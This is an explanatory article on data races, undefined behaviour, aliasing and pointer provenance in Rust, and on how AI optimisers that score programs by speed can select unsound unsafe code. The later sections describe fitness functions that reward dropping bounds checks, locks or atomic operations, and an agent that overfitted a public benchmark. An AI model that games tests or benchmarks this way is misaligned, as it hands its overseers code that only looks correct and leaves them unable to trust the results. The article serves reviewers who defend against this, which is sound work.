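# Undefined behaviour and data races in parallel code written by AI optimisers

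## Background: shared memory, unsafe code and AI optimisers

In an AI optimiser, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and an automatic evaluator keeps the versions that pass tests and run fastest. Programmers now use these systems on parallel code, in which several parts of a program work on the same data at once. The fastest version sometimes reads and writes memory without the checks the language normally imposes, and such code can break the language's rules and still pass every test. The problem is unusually easy to see in Rust, a systems programming language, because its compiler enforces most of those rules and the programmer must mark the places where it cannot.

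### Threads and the lost update

A thread is a sequence of instructions that a processor carries out in order. Every program starts with one thread and may start more, and on a processor with several cores they run at the same time. Operating systems keep separate programs out of one another's memory. But threads inside one program share memory and interact through it, as Mara Bos explains in *Basics of Rust Concurrency*, the opening chapter of her textbook.

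Suppose a counter in shared memory holds 0 and two threads each add 1 to it. To add 1, a thread reads the counter, computes the new value, and writes it back. The steps of one thread can fall between the steps of the other.

| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Counter in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | reads 0 | 0 |
| 3 | computes 1 | | 0 |
| 4 | | computes 1 | 0 |
| 5 | writes 1 | | 1 |
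| 6 | | writes 1 | 1 |

The threads have made two additions, but the counter is 1. Programmers call this a lost update. If thread B had read the counter after thread A wrote to it, the result would have been 2. A particular order of steps is called a schedule. The operating system and the hardware determine the schedule anew on each run, so the same program can give 2 a thousand times and then give 1.

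If the two additions use ordinary reads and writes, they also form a data race. Rust's *Module atomic*, the standard library's page on atomic types, gives the exact definition, and Rust takes these rules from C++. Two accesses conflict if they touch overlapping memory and at least one is a write. Conflicting accesses race if at least one is not atomic and neither happens before the other. "Happens before" refers to the ordering that synchronisation creates between threads, for example when one thread waits for another to finish.

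Programmers have two common ways to remove the race. A lock, or mutex, lets one thread at a time use the data and makes the others wait. An atomic operation is an indivisible memory access that the language allows several threads to make at once. For example, an atomic "fetch and add" reads the counter, adds to it and writes the result back as one step.

A race condition is a broader kind of bug, in which the result depends on the timing of the threads, and a program can have one without a data race. *Rust Prevents Data Races, Not Race Conditions*, by the Rust consultancy corrode, repeats the counter example with four threads, each adding 1 a hundred thousand times. Each read and write is atomic, but they are separate operations, so another thread can change the counter between them. The total should have been 400,000, but one run gave 305,352 and another 168,582. When a single fetch-and-add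 replaced the separate read and write, the program printed 400,000 every time.

Locks leave the same gap if the programmer releases them too early. In another of corrode's examples, two threads each try to withdraw $100 from an account that holds $100. Each thread locks the account to check the balance, releases it, and locks it again to take the money. Both can pass the check before either withdraws, and the account ends at minus $100. The program is wrong, but it has no data race, so the language still defines what each of its steps does.

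### What a compiler may assume

A compiler translates source code into processor instructions. In doing so, it reorders and merges operations and deletes those that cannot affect the result. To determine what can affect the result, it needs facts about the program, many of which it cannot check. Languages such as C, C++ and Rust therefore forbid certain operations and let the compiler assume they never happen. Performing one of these operations is called undefined behaviour, and a program that does so has no guaranteed meaning.

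Bos gives the example of a short function that uses references, which are pointers that carry a guarantee about what else may access the value. A shared reference normally allows reading. An exclusive reference allows writing, and nothing else may access the same value while that reference is in use. The function takes a shared reference to one integer and an exclusive reference to another. It reads the first integer, adds 1 to the second, reads the first again, and calls another function if the two readings differ. Under the rules, the two references cannot point to the same integer, so the readings cannot differ and the compiler may delete the call.

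Suppose a programmer bypasses the rules and makes both references point at the same integer. The compiled program may no longer contain the call, even though anyone reading the source would expect the two readings to differ and the call to run.

Ralf Jung, who researches the semantics of Rust, argues in *Undefined Behavior deserves a better reputation* (2021) that undefined behaviour lets programmers tell the compiler what they know about their code, so that it can optimise more. How much faster this makes programs is less certain. *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (Popescu, 2025) measured the effect with LLVM, the compiler framework that Rust also uses, and found minimal whole-program gains for the benchmarks and categories of undefined behaviour it studied. This result applies to C and C++, and is relevant to language designers. It does not make undefined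 behaviour in an existing program safe, because compilers still assume that undefined behaviour never occurs, even when the assumption doesn't make the program faster.

*Don't Look UB* (Isemann, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2023) describes a program with undefined behaviour as "de facto meaningless" and points out that compilers, by default, need not diagnose the condition. For the racing counter, 1 and 2 are therefore the likely outcomes, but not the only possible ones. The compiler may split a write in two or move it elsewhere, and the symptom may appear much later in an unrelated part of the program.

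The primary source on what counts as undefined behaviour in Rust is *Behavior considered undefined*, a chapter of the Rust Reference, the language's manual. The list begins with data races, followed by reading or writing through a pointer that is dangling (it points to memory that is not, or is no longer, a live allocation) or misaligned (its address is not a multiple of the alignment the type requires). It also includes breaking the rules on aliasing, where two pointers or references lead to the same memory, and producing an invalid value, such as a boolean that is neither true nor false.

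Rust's maintainers warn that their list of undefined behaviour is not exhaustive and may grow or shrink, so it can't serve as a complete checklist. The exact aliasing rules are still undecided, with more than one formal proposal for them, and no formal model yet covers everything that unsafe code may and may not do. The maintainers also treat undefined behaviour as a property of the whole program. If a Rust program calls a C function that has undefined behaviour under the rules of C, the Rust code can be affected too.

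### Safe Rust and the unsafe block

Most Rust code is safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler rules out undefined behaviour. The Rustonomicon, Rust's handbook for unsafe code, states that "No matter what, Safe Rust can't cause Undefined Behavior." This guarantee rests largely on the rule that a value may have either many shared references or one exclusive reference at any moment, but not both. Two threads that add to a plain counter would each need an exclusive reference to it, so the compiler rejects the program. The programmer has to use a lock or an atomic counter instead.

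Safe Rust promises only the absence of undefined behaviour. According to *Data Races and Race Conditions*, a chapter of the same handbook, a program still counts as safe if it deadlocks (its threads wait for each other forever) or gives a nonsensical answer because of bad synchronisation. A program that overdraws the bank account can therefore be written in safe Rust.

An unsafe block is a part of a Rust program, introduced by the keyword `unsafe`, that may use operations whose correctness the programmer, not the compiler, must ensure. The most important of these for fast parallel code is reading or writing memory through a raw pointer, which is a memory address. The compiler does not check whether other code is using the memory at that address. An unsafe block may also call functions marked unsafe, such as one that reads an array element without checking that the index is in range. It can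 also read or change global variables that every thread can access.

Undefined behaviour is still forbidden in an unsafe block, but the block's author, rather than the compiler, is responsible for avoiding it. The author must ensure that no safe code that uses the block, including code not yet written, can trigger undefined behaviour through it. Unsafe code is called sound if it meets this standard and unsound otherwise.

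Here is the counter once more, this time with a raw pointer:

```rust
struct Counter(*mut u64);
unsafe impl Sync for Counter {}

impl Counter {
    fn add_one(&self) {
        unsafe { *self.0 += 1 }
    }
}
```

The first line wraps a raw pointer to an integer. By default, the compiler does not let threads share a raw pointer. In the second line, the programmer overrides this by declaring that sharing a `Counter` is harmless, which the compiler accepts but cannot check. Two threads can then call `add_one` at the same time from entirely safe code, causing the data race shown in the table above. The code is unsound even if the current program calls `add_one` from only one thread, because other safe code could call it from several.

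Published libraries have contained this mistake. *RustMC* (Pearce, Lange and O'Keeffe, 2025) cites `internment`, a Rust library that declared one of its types safe to share between threads even when the contents were not. *RustMC* also describes a data race that occurs without such a declaration, in which a Rust program starts several threads that each call a small C function, which increments a global counter without synchronisation.

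A mistake in safe code can make an unsafe block unsound. The Rustonomicon gives an example of a function that checks that an index is less than the length of an array and then, in an unsafe block, reads the element without a further check. The function is sound, but if "less than" is changed to "less than or equal to", safe code can use it to read one element past the end. A reviewer who inspects only the unsafe blocks of a rewrite would miss this edit because it is outside the block. The Rustonomicon advises that the reliable boundary for containing unsafe code is the module, the unit of code within which private data stays private.

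Timing can cause the same problem. In an example from Rust's chapter on races, an array has four elements and an atomic index starts at 0. One thread adds 10 to the index. Another checks that the index is in range, then loads it again and reads the array without a bounds check. If the addition happens between the check and the second load, the second thread reads far outside the array. This can happen even though every access to the index is atomic and there is therefore no data race on it.

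*We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems* (Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "unsafe" code, which uses the keyword, from "unsound" code, which may exhibit undefined behaviour. Rust's own mutex, for example, contains unsafe code but is sound. Tiffany and colleagues cite a study of the 500 most-used Rust libraries in which more than half called into unsafe code, even excluding the standard library. Banning all unsafe code would therefore exclude most practical Rust programs. A reviewer can reasonably ask instead for a reason to believe that a new unsafe block is sound.

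### The optimiser and its evidence

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an example of an AI optimiser. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The system puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt, and a language model proposes a modification. The system then compiles the new program and runs the evaluator on it. Only the best-scoring correct programs go back into the database for use in the next round. The score is the fitness function. When the goal is speed, a program that fails a test usually scores zero, and among the rest, faster programs score higher. In *ParEVO* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for parallel code, the score is essentially 1 divided by the running time. In such a loop, a "correct" program is one that compiled and passed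 the evaluator's checks.

These systems are in ordinary use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the company's own system as a core component of its infrastructure. The company made the system generally available in July 2026, according to an update to the original announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). A single programmer with a coding agent can run much the same loop from a prompt. For *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, Woolf (2026) told an agent to make every benchmark at least 1.2 times faster than a recorded baseline and to keep going until it ran out of ideas. He reports speedups of 2 to 20 times, depending on the domain. He allowed any technique except adding `unsafe` code, and concedes that this restriction may rule out the fastest version.

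Without that restriction, a reviewer may have to accept or reject a rewrite full of raw pointers that passed the tests and ran faster than its rivals. Passing means that one compiled version gave the expected outputs on one machine, for the tested inputs and under the schedules that happened to occur. The program may still lose an update under another schedule, and the next compiler release may delete a step on which the right answer depended. Soundness must also hold for every safe caller that anyone might write, and a test suite contains only a few of them.

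A fast benchmark time is evidence of speed on the workload that was timed. Luu's *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a text-search engine with access to a public benchmark suite. The engine was heavily overfitted to that suite until the agent learned that a second, held-back benchmark existed. Parallel code has a further problem that a held-back benchmark does not solve. Locks and atomic operations take time, so a program that wrongly omits one will often run faster, and the fitness function scores the omission as an improvement.

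## The rules that raw-pointer parallel code can break

Parallel code that uses raw pointers can break three rules. Threads must not race on ordinary memory. While an exclusive reference is in use, the program must not access the same memory through a pointer or reference not derived from it. A pointer may access only the memory it has permission for, and may write only if that permission includes writing. The compiler optimises code assuming the program follows all three rules. When a program breaks one, the fault may appear only in an optimised build, or only on some processors.

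### Data races and happens-before

Whether conflicting accesses to ordinary memory race depends on the happens-before order between them, which is not a matter of clock time. Within a thread, each step happens before the next. Between threads, the order comes from synchronisation:

- Whatever a thread does before starting a second thread happens before everything in the second thread.
- Everything in a thread happens before the return of the `join` call that waits for it to finish.
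- Whatever a thread does before unlocking a mutex happens before whatever another thread does after locking it next.

The order is also transitive, so if A happens before B and B happens before C, then A happens before C. A write that finishes a second before a read still races with it if no chain of these orderings connects them.

Rust's documentation for atomic types gives an example of two threads writing to one integer. One thread stores 1 atomically, and the other stores 2 with an ordinary write. If the threads run concurrently, this is undefined behaviour, even though one of the writes is atomic. The behaviour is defined if the program joins the first thread before starting the second. Making both accesses atomic isn't always enough, because unordered atomic accesses that conflict must cover exactly the same bytes. A rewrite that updates eight one-byte counters with a single eight-byte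 atomic store can therefore still have undefined behaviour.

The rule tells the compiler that, in a stretch of code without synchronisation, no other thread changes the data that the code is using. The compiler can then keep a value in a register instead of reading memory again. Adve and Boehm (2012), in *You Don't Know Jack about Shared Variables or Memory Models*, show what this does to a thread that waits for an ordinary flag. In Rust the loop would look like this:

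```rust
while unsafe { !DONE } {}
```

Nothing inside the loop changes `DONE`, so the compiler may read it once, before the loop starts:

```rust
let tmp = unsafe { DONE };
while !tmp {}
```

The loop ends at once if another thread has already set the flag, but otherwise it never ends, because the program doesn't read the flag again. A test in which the other thread always finishes first will pass, and an unoptimised build of the same source may pass too.

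Adve and Boehm explain that a race-free program behaves as though the computer ran one step of one thread at a time, in some interleaving. This property is called sequential consistency. It lets a reviewer reason with simple schedules, like the counter table earlier, and ignore reordering by the compiler and processor. The guarantee covers programs that synchronise with locks or the strongest kind of atomic operation. Weaker atomic operations need more care.

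### Memory ordering, and why x86 hides mistakes

In the message-passing pattern, thread A writes `DATA` and then sets the flag `READY`. Thread B waits for the flag and then reads `DATA`. `DATA` starts at 0 and `READY` at false.

```rust
// Thread A
unsafe { DATA = 42 };
READY.store(true, Ordering::Release);

// Thread B
while !READY.load(Ordering::Acquire) {}
let value = unsafe { DATA };
```

*Nondeterminism is Unavoidable, but Data Races are Pure Evil* (Boehm, 2012) describes several ways the program could fail if `READY` were an ordinary variable. The compiler could move the flag's read out of the loop, as above. The compiler or the processor could make A's two writes visible in the opposite order, so that B sees the flag set while `DATA` is still 0. Or B's processor could read `DATA` early, before its last read of the flag. The last two are visibility bugs, in which thread B does not see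 the 42 that thread A wrote.

Making the flag atomic stops the endless loop, but it doesn't by itself fix the visibility bugs. Every atomic operation in Rust takes an argument that sets its memory ordering, which is how strictly it orders the accesses around it. `Relaxed` makes the access indivisible but doesn't order accesses to other memory. If both operations on `READY` used `Relaxed`, there would be no happens-before chain from the write of `DATA` to the read, so the two would still race and B could still get 0.

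`Release` and `Acquire` create the missing happens-before relation between the threads. *Atomic operations library*, a chapter of a draft C++ standard whose rules Rust shares, specifies that a release operation synchronises with an acquire operation that reads the value it wrote. In the example, A's write to `DATA` happens before its release store, which happens before the acquire load that sees `true`, which happens before B reads `DATA`. B must therefore read 42. WG21 (2007), a C++ standards committee paper, uses a similar chain to show that an assertion about the received value cannot fail. If either the store or the load is `Relaxed`, this ordering is no longer guaranteed.

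`Relaxed` has correct uses. If several threads add to a counter with an atomic fetch-and-add and the program reads the total only after joining them, the counter needs no ordering of its own. Reviewers should be suspicious when code uses a `Relaxed` variable to signal that other data is ready.

`SeqCst`, short for sequentially consistent, is the strongest ordering. It adds a single order of all `SeqCst` operations that every thread agrees on. Some algorithms need this. Suppose two threads each set their own flag, then read the other's, and enter a protected region only if the other flag is still false. With `Release` and `Acquire`, both can read false and enter together.

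Adve and Boehm explain that nearly all processors let a core hold its writes in a private store buffer before other cores can see them. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and many servers, a core's ordinary writes become visible to other cores in the order it made them, and its reads also keep their order. But a core may complete a later read while an earlier write is still in the buffer, so both threads can find each other's flags false. Arm processors, used in phones and a growing number of servers, also allow two writes by one core to become visible in either order, and a later read to complete before an earlier one.

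| Ordering | What it guarantees | Typical store on x86 | Typical store on 64-bit Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Relaxed` | The access itself is indivisible | Ordinary store | Ordinary store |
| `Release`, paired with `Acquire` | The reader also sees the writer's earlier writes | Ordinary store | Special release store |
| `SeqCst` | All threads also agree on one order of `SeqCst` operations | Store that also empties the store buffer | Special release store |

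Weakening `Release` to `Relaxed` on x86 may therefore produce exactly the same machine code, which passes the same tests, but the source is still wrong. A build for Arm can fail, and so can a later x86 build in which the compiler reorders the two writes. Adve and Boehm warn that failures from hardware reordering will be very rare and that testing may well miss them. A search for faster code is more likely to select a change from `SeqCst` to `Release`, since on x86 this makes each store faster.

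### The dispute over benign races

Some programmers believe that certain data races are benign, meaning harmless in practice. They typically cite a statistics counter that only needs to be roughly right, or a flag to which several threads write the same value. Milewski (2014) discusses examples from the Windows kernel that worked. Bos notes in *Memory Ordering*, a chapter of her textbook, that atomic and ordinary stores are the same on most processors, so one could argue that the language's rules are stricter than necessary. Researchers have also disagreed about benign races, which Candea, Zamfir and Kasikci (2015) called "the subject of vigorous scientific debate".

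The argument that a race is harmless is strongest for a particular compiled program, because someone who has the machine code and knows the processor can sometimes show that the race does no damage. Milewski says the kernel examples work because a specific compiler built them for a specific processor. But a reviewer normally accepts source code, which other people will compile again. Mozilla's engineering blog makes the same distinction for C and C++, and calls the answer from checking one compiler's output "both incomplete and temporary".

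Adve and Boehm observed real code in which two threads incrementing a rough counter without a lock routinely missed about half the counts. A thread could lose far more counts by reading 0 at the start, pausing for a long time, and writing 1 just before the program ends. The count can also be too high. If the counter takes up two machine words, one thread can write the upper word, another can complete an increment, and the first can then write its outdated lower word. In their example, which uses decimal for simplicity, incrementing 999 twice gives 2000.

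Those errors affect only the counter. In *Why Undefined Semantics for C++ Data Races?*, Boehm gives an example in which a data race makes the program jump to an arbitrary address. A thread copies a shared variable `x` into a local variable `i`, checks that `i` is less than 2, runs some complicated code and then uses `i` to choose between branches. The compiler needs the register that holds `i`, and since `i` and `x` should still be equal, it discards `i` and later reads `x` again. It also uses a table of jump addresses for the branches and omits the range check, because `i` can only be 0 or 1. If another thread sets `x` to 5 in the meantime, the program reads the sixth entry of a two-entry table and jumps to whatever address it finds there. The programmer may have been willing to accept an outdated value of `x`, but nothing in the source code suggests a wild jump. Boehm concedes that it appears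 difficult to make existing compilers do this, but he argues that each optimisation is ordinary and that compiler writers would refuse to rule out the combination.

Boehm (2011), in *How to Miscompile Programs with "Benign" Data Races*, argues that parallel code can fail even when several threads write the same value, which looks like the safest case. One of the optimisations he considers keeps a variable in a register while a loop increments it, then writes the register back to memory. Suppose `x` starts at 0, and two threads each run such a loop on `x` and then set `x` to 1. If both loops happen to run zero times, the source program only writes 1, but in the compiled program each thread also writes the old value back after its loop. One thread may finish, read `x` and get 0 instead of 1, because the other has just written the 0 from its register. The compiler is allowed to add this write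 because the thread is about to write `x` anyway, and in a race-free program no other thread could observe it.

In his 2012 talk, Boehm quotes Sarita Adve's view that data races are "evil with no exceptions". For source code in C++ or Rust, she and Boehm have the stronger argument, mainly because avoiding races slows programs so little. Boehm points out that on x86, atomic loads and all but the strongest atomic stores impose only mild constraints on the compiler, so where a race happens to work, an atomic version can probably compile to the same instructions. He also timed a program that finds prime numbers on a 32-core x86 machine with plain stores, atomic stores and locks, and concluded that races don't improve scalability significantly. That is one benchmark, which he suspected was limited by memory bandwidth, and an AI optimiser may well gain a few per cent by dropping an atomic operation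 elsewhere. For instance, an atomic fetch-and-add is slower than an ordinary increment. But someone who wants only a rough count can use a separate `Relaxed` load and store, which loses updates just as the racy version does but has defined behaviour.

Flanagan and Freund (2010), in *Adversarial Memory for Detecting Destructive Races*, describe sorting harmful races from harmless ones by hand as difficult, time-consuming and prone to error. A reviewer can avoid this work by treating every race in a rewrite as a defect, and the fix is usually small.

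### Aliasing: one location, two routes

Even a single-threaded program can break the aliasing rule. The following function writes 1 through an exclusive reference, writes 2 through a raw pointer, and then returns the value read through the reference.

```rust
fn write_both(x: &mut i32, p: *mut i32) -> i32 {
    *x = 1;
    unsafe { *p = 2 };
    *x
}

let mut v = 0;
let p = &raw mut v;
let result = write_both(unsafe { &mut *p }, p);
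```

The last three lines call the function with `x` and `p` both leading to `v`. As written, the function writes 1, overwrites it with 2 and returns 2, but an optimised build may return 1. The compiler may assume, as in Bos's example, that nothing else changes the value behind an exclusive reference, so it can skip the read and return the constant 1. Chugh explains that Rust passes this assumption to LLVM by marking the argument `noalias`, which applies for the duration of the call. *Tree Borrows* (Villani, Hostert and colleagues, 2025) uses a close variant with two exclusive references to show why unsafe code needs precise aliasing rules.

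Breaking these rules can cause worse errors than a wrong number. *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example function that receives a raw pointer and a `Box`, a pointer that owns its memory, both leading to the same byte. The function checks that the byte is 0, writes 42 through the raw pointer, and releases the memory if the byte is not 42. In the source, that release can never run. But the compiler assumes that the raw pointer did not access the box's contents, so it treats the byte as still 0 and makes the release unconditional. The box then releases the same memory again when the function ends. This double free, a serious memory error, occurs only with optimisations on.

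In parallel code, aliasing faults often come from references that cover more memory than the thread needs. Suppose two threads each turn a shared raw pointer into an exclusive reference to a whole array, and each then writes only to its own half. The writes do not race, because the threads never touch the same element. But Rust's language reference requires that, while an exclusive reference is live, no other reference points to its memory. Both references cover the whole array, so the program breaks this rule. Limiting each reference to its own thread's half would avoid the problem.

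### Stacked Borrows and Tree Borrows

The "no other route" rule has to allow a second pointer to exist, because safe Rust lets a programmer make one exclusive reference from another, use the new one for a while, and then return to the old one. An aliasing model has to define exactly which code is allowed, accepting all such safe code and rejecting the call to `write_both`. The two main proposals both give pointers identities, called tags, and record which pointer came from which.

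Stacked Borrows keeps the record as a stack. A new pointer goes on top of the one it came from. Using a lower pointer generally removes the exclusive references above it, and using a pointer no longer on the stack is undefined behaviour.

Tree Borrows arranges references in a tree, where each is a child of the one it came from, and gives each a state. An exclusive reference starts as Reserved. While Reserved, it lets other pointers read the memory. Its first write makes it Unique. If a pointer outside its branch then reads the memory, the reference becomes Frozen and can only read. If an outside pointer writes, the reference becomes Disabled, and using it again is undefined behaviour. A raw pointer has no place of its own in the tree and shares that of the reference or variable it came from.

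Here is the call to `write_both` under each model:

| Step | Stacked Borrows | Tree Borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Create `p` from `v` | Stack is `v`, `p` | `p` shares the tag of `v` |
| Create `x` from `p` | Stack is `v`, `p`, `x` | `x` is a child of `v`, in state Reserved |
| Write 1 through `x` | `x` is on top, so this is allowed | `x` becomes Unique |
| Write 2 through `p` | `p` is below `x`, so `x` leaves the stack | An outside write, so `x` becomes Disabled |
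| Read through `x` | `x` is gone: undefined behaviour | `x` is Disabled: undefined behaviour |

The table omits a rule, present in both models, that nothing may invalidate a reference passed to a function as an argument until that function returns. Under this rule, the error occurs one step earlier, at the write through `p`. The program has undefined behaviour either way, so the compiler may make the function return 1.

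If the function made its raw pointer from `x` after writing 1, both models would accept the write of 2 and the read that follows. The compiled function would then have to return 2. Only the source of the raw pointer would change, while the addresses and values would stay the same.

Villani and colleagues designed Tree Borrows to fix several problems with the older Stacked Borrows model. Stacked Borrows prevents the compiler from swapping two neighbouring reads, which is a basic optimisation. Programmers used to C also often take a reference to an array's first element, turn it into a raw pointer, and step through the whole array. Stacked Borrows confines that pointer to the first element, so using it to access later elements is undefined behaviour. Tree Borrows allows this. The difference matters for parallel rewrites, which tend to give each thread a base pointer and an offset.

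Villani and colleagues compared the models on existing code by running the tests of the 30,000 most-downloaded Rust libraries in Miri, an interpreter that reports undefined behaviour. Of about 675,000 tests, roughly 460,000 ran cleanly with aliasing checks off. With the checks on, 6,568 of these violated Stacked Borrows and 3,023 violated Tree Borrows, 54% fewer. Only 31 tests passed under Stacked Borrows and failed under Tree Borrows. The comparison somewhat favours Stacked Borrows, the older model, because some library authors had already used Miri to remove violations of it. However, 451 tests timed out under Tree Borrows, compared with 63 under Stacked Borrows, and these timeouts could hide a few more violations.

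Villani and colleagues also wrote machine-checked proofs that Tree Borrows keeps most of the compiler optimisations that Stacked Borrows allowed, except for inserting a new write before a function's first write. They also proved that it lets the compiler reorder reads. The test results and proofs make a good case for Tree Borrows, but it isn't always more lenient. It rejects some code that Stacked Borrows accepts, in which a program writes through a raw pointer, reads the original variable directly, and then writes through the pointer again.

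Rust has yet to officially adopt either model, though its *BorrowSanitizer* project goal for 2026 calls Tree Borrows the "latest" one. *From Stacks to Trees (2023)*, the post on Ralf Jung's blog that introduced Tree Borrows, presents both as ways to explore trade-offs before Rust decides on official rules. According to *Towards verifying unsafe Rust programs against Rust's pointer-aliasing restrictions (2026)*, the final rules will likely forbid less than the current ones.

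For now, a reviewer can require a rewrite to rely only on guarantees in the standard library's documentation. Rust's *Module ptr* states that a raw pointer made from a reference stays valid as long as the memory exists and the program uses only raw pointers to access it. This guarantee does not cover code that alternates between the reference and the pointer, even where Tree Borrows would accept it.

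### Provenance: what a pointer may do

Both aliasing models depend on where a pointer came from, and an address alone doesn't record that. In Rust a pointer therefore has two parts, an address and a provenance. Rust (2023), the proposal that made provenance part of the language, explains that accessing an address can be fine with one provenance and undefined behaviour with another. Provenance limits which bytes the pointer may access, for how long, and whether it may write or only read. A pointer made from another can lose permissions but never gain any.

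Provenance is part of the rules by which the compiler reasons, and normally nothing stores it while the program runs. Suppose two arrays are next to each other in memory. A pointer made from the first array and moved just past its end has the same address as the start of the second, so a write through it would land in the second array. But the pointer's provenance covers only the first, so the compiler may assume that the second has not changed and reuse a value the program read from it earlier.

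Casting a pointer to an integer keeps the address only, and an integer has no provenance. Parallel code is a natural place for such casts. Threads may share integers freely, unlike raw pointers, so this compiles:

```rust
let addr = data.as_mut_ptr() as usize;
thread::scope(|s| {
    s.spawn(move || unsafe { *(addr as *mut u64) = 1 });
    s.spawn(move || unsafe { *(addr as *mut u64).add(1) = 2 });
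});
```

The cast to `usize`, an integer type, gets past the compiler's check on sharing pointers, but when each thread casts the integer back, the new pointer needs a provenance. In Rust, the first cast "exposes" the original pointer's provenance, and the second picks up one that the program has exposed. If the program has exposed several, Rust's *with_exposed_provenance* documentation gives no guarantee about which one the pointer gets. If none of them permits the access, the program has undefined behaviour. The aliasing rules still apply, so casting a pointer to an integer and back does not make it valid again after another access has invalidated it.

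The example above is probably fine, since the two threads write to different elements and the original pointer could write to both. But the meaning of such casts is less settled than the rest of the language. According to the standard library's documentation, a satisfactory definition may not exist, and checking tools handle such code poorly. The documentation recommends keeping a real pointer and changing only its address, with functions such as `with_addr`, and using `AtomicPtr` rather than an atomic integer for a pointer that several threads update.

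A cast can also make a read-only pointer look writable:

```rust
fn bump(data: &[u64]) -> u64 {
    let before = data[0];
    let p = data.as_ptr() as *mut u64;
    unsafe { *p = before + 1 };
    data[0]
}
```

The function receives a shared reference, which only permits reading. Casting it to `*mut u64` makes the compiler accept the write but does not grant permission to write. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries (2024)* explains that, under Tree Borrows, the shared reference is Frozen and casting it to a raw pointer does not change that. Writing through `p` is therefore undefined behaviour, and the compiler may return `before` instead of reading `data[0]` again.

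This rule allows useful optimisations. Villani and colleagues describe a function that receives a shared reference and calls unknown code in a loop, passing it the referenced value each time. Because nothing may change that value while the function runs, the compiler can read it once before the loop instead of on every iteration.

A parallel rewrite can break the rule even when its threads never write to the same element. Many threads can hold a shared reference at once, so a rewrite might give each thread a shared reference to the output array. Each thread then casts its reference to a writable pointer and fills its own part of the array. A lock would add nothing here, but every write is still undefined behaviour because the pointers came from a shared reference, even if the array's owner could have written to it. A write that leaves the memory's contents unchanged is also undefined behaviour,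 because the language reference counts it as a mutation.

To write legally, the program must take its pointer from an exclusive reference, for example with `as_mut_ptr`, or keep the data in an `UnsafeCell`, which marks contents that may change behind a shared reference. Rust builds its locks and atomic types on `UnsafeCell`. It allows writes but does not synchronise them, so two threads that write to the same element through an `UnsafeCell` still have a data race.

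## How a search for speed selects unsafe code

An AI optimiser can produce code that breaks these rules without anyone intending it to, because its score rewards speed. Yang and colleagues presented ParEVO, from Yale and Google DeepMind, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It is a useful case because they describe its score, selection rule and tests in detail.

### ParEVO's loop

ParEVO writes parallel C++ and Rust for irregular data, such as sparse graphs and unbalanced trees, where the input determines which elements each task touches. The search starts from a working program or from a description of the problem. It keeps a population of candidate programs and stores each one's test results and running time, along with any compiler messages or reasons for failure. The fitness of a candidate x is:

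```text
f(x) = 0                 if x fails to compile or fails a test
f(x) = 1 / (T(x) + ε)    if x passes
```

Here T(x) is the running time and ε is a small constant. A candidate also scores 0 if it times out or if its outputs differ across five stress-test runs. When the search ends, ParEVO returns the candidate with the highest score.

In each round, the three fastest passing programs go into the next prompt, together with five chosen for variety to keep the search from settling too early on one approach. The five come from a grid that sorts programs by source code length and by how much their text differs from the rest of the population. Each cell holds one program, and a new candidate replaces it only if it scores higher. In Yang and colleagues' tests on competition problems, programs were on average 1.5 times as fast as the first passing version after 10 rounds, and 2.2 times as fast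 after 30.

Neither axis of the grid measures safety. Suppose a candidate copies an existing program but omits one bounds check. Its length and wording barely change, so it probably falls in the same cell, and if it runs slightly faster, it replaces the original. It may then appear in the next prompt as an example of good code, and the model can remove similar checks elsewhere.

ParEVO's main defence against concurrency bugs is to run each candidate five times on very large inputs (about 10 million vertices). Yang and colleagues say this forces hidden bugs to show up as failures. They chose running the code over a language model's judgement because language models process code as text, so they miss the timing between threads and tend to report data races that don't exist. An earlier study by Singh and others had also found language models unreliable at verifying low-level parallel code.

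These are good reasons not to let a language model decide alone, but a program with a data race can still produce five correct outputs by chance. Yang and colleagues say their tests are designed to catch races "that lead to incorrect output", which excludes races that leave the output correct. They also list sanitisers, which are checks that a compiler adds to a program to report errors as it runs, among the tools that should judge the code. But their fitness function does not include sanitiser results, and they report running a race detector only on their C++ training data.

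### What the score leaves out

Suppose a program takes 100 milliseconds and scores about 10, and removing one of its bounds checks cuts the time to 98 milliseconds and raises the score to about 10.2. The faster version is correct only if the index is always in range, but the score doesn't depend on whether anyone has shown this. The same is true of removing an atomic operation, a lock, or a copy that kept two threads from sharing an array.

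The strength of this pressure depends on how much the check slows the code. *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance* (2026) compared Rust programs with C versions, which have no bounds checks. One Rust merge sort was up to 68% slower. The checks prevented the compiler from using conditional moves, which choose between two values without a jump, and left branches that the processor could not predict. Clearing temporary buffers also took time. PageRank, which ranks the vertices of a graph, was about 40% slower, partly because the compiler could not remove some redundant checks. Quicksort was at most 7% slower, and several other Rust programs ran faster than the C versions. Removing checks would therefore speed up some loops a lot and others hardly at all.

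The time saved by removing atomic operations varies too. Replacing a `Relaxed` load or store with an ordinary one seldom saves much, but removing stronger orderings, fetch-and-add operations or locks can save more. The score doesn't measure safety, and sometimes the safer program is also the faster one. In one of ParEVO's own Rust rewrites, the fastest version used `Relaxed` atomics where the human-written program had a data race.

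In Rust, the need to compile also favours unsafe code. The compiler rejects safe code that could contain a data race, so such a candidate scores 0, and the error message goes into the candidate's record. The model can respond by redesigning the algorithm or by casting a pointer to an integer and writing through it in an unsafe block. Either change can earn a positive score, but the cast is usually the smaller edit. Woolf banned `unsafe` code in his own optimisation runs, which prevented this workaround and meant that the compiler checked every candidate for data races. C++ has no comparable check at compile time.

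### Why people write unsafe code for the same problems

Human experts also turn to unsafe code for irregular algorithms. In *Brief Announcement*, Abdi, Zhang and Jeffrey (2023) describe their Rust translation of 12 programs from the Problem-Based Benchmark Suite, a C++ collection of fast parallel algorithms. They wanted to know when Rust delivers "fearless concurrency", its promise that programmers will find concurrency errors while writing the code and not after release.

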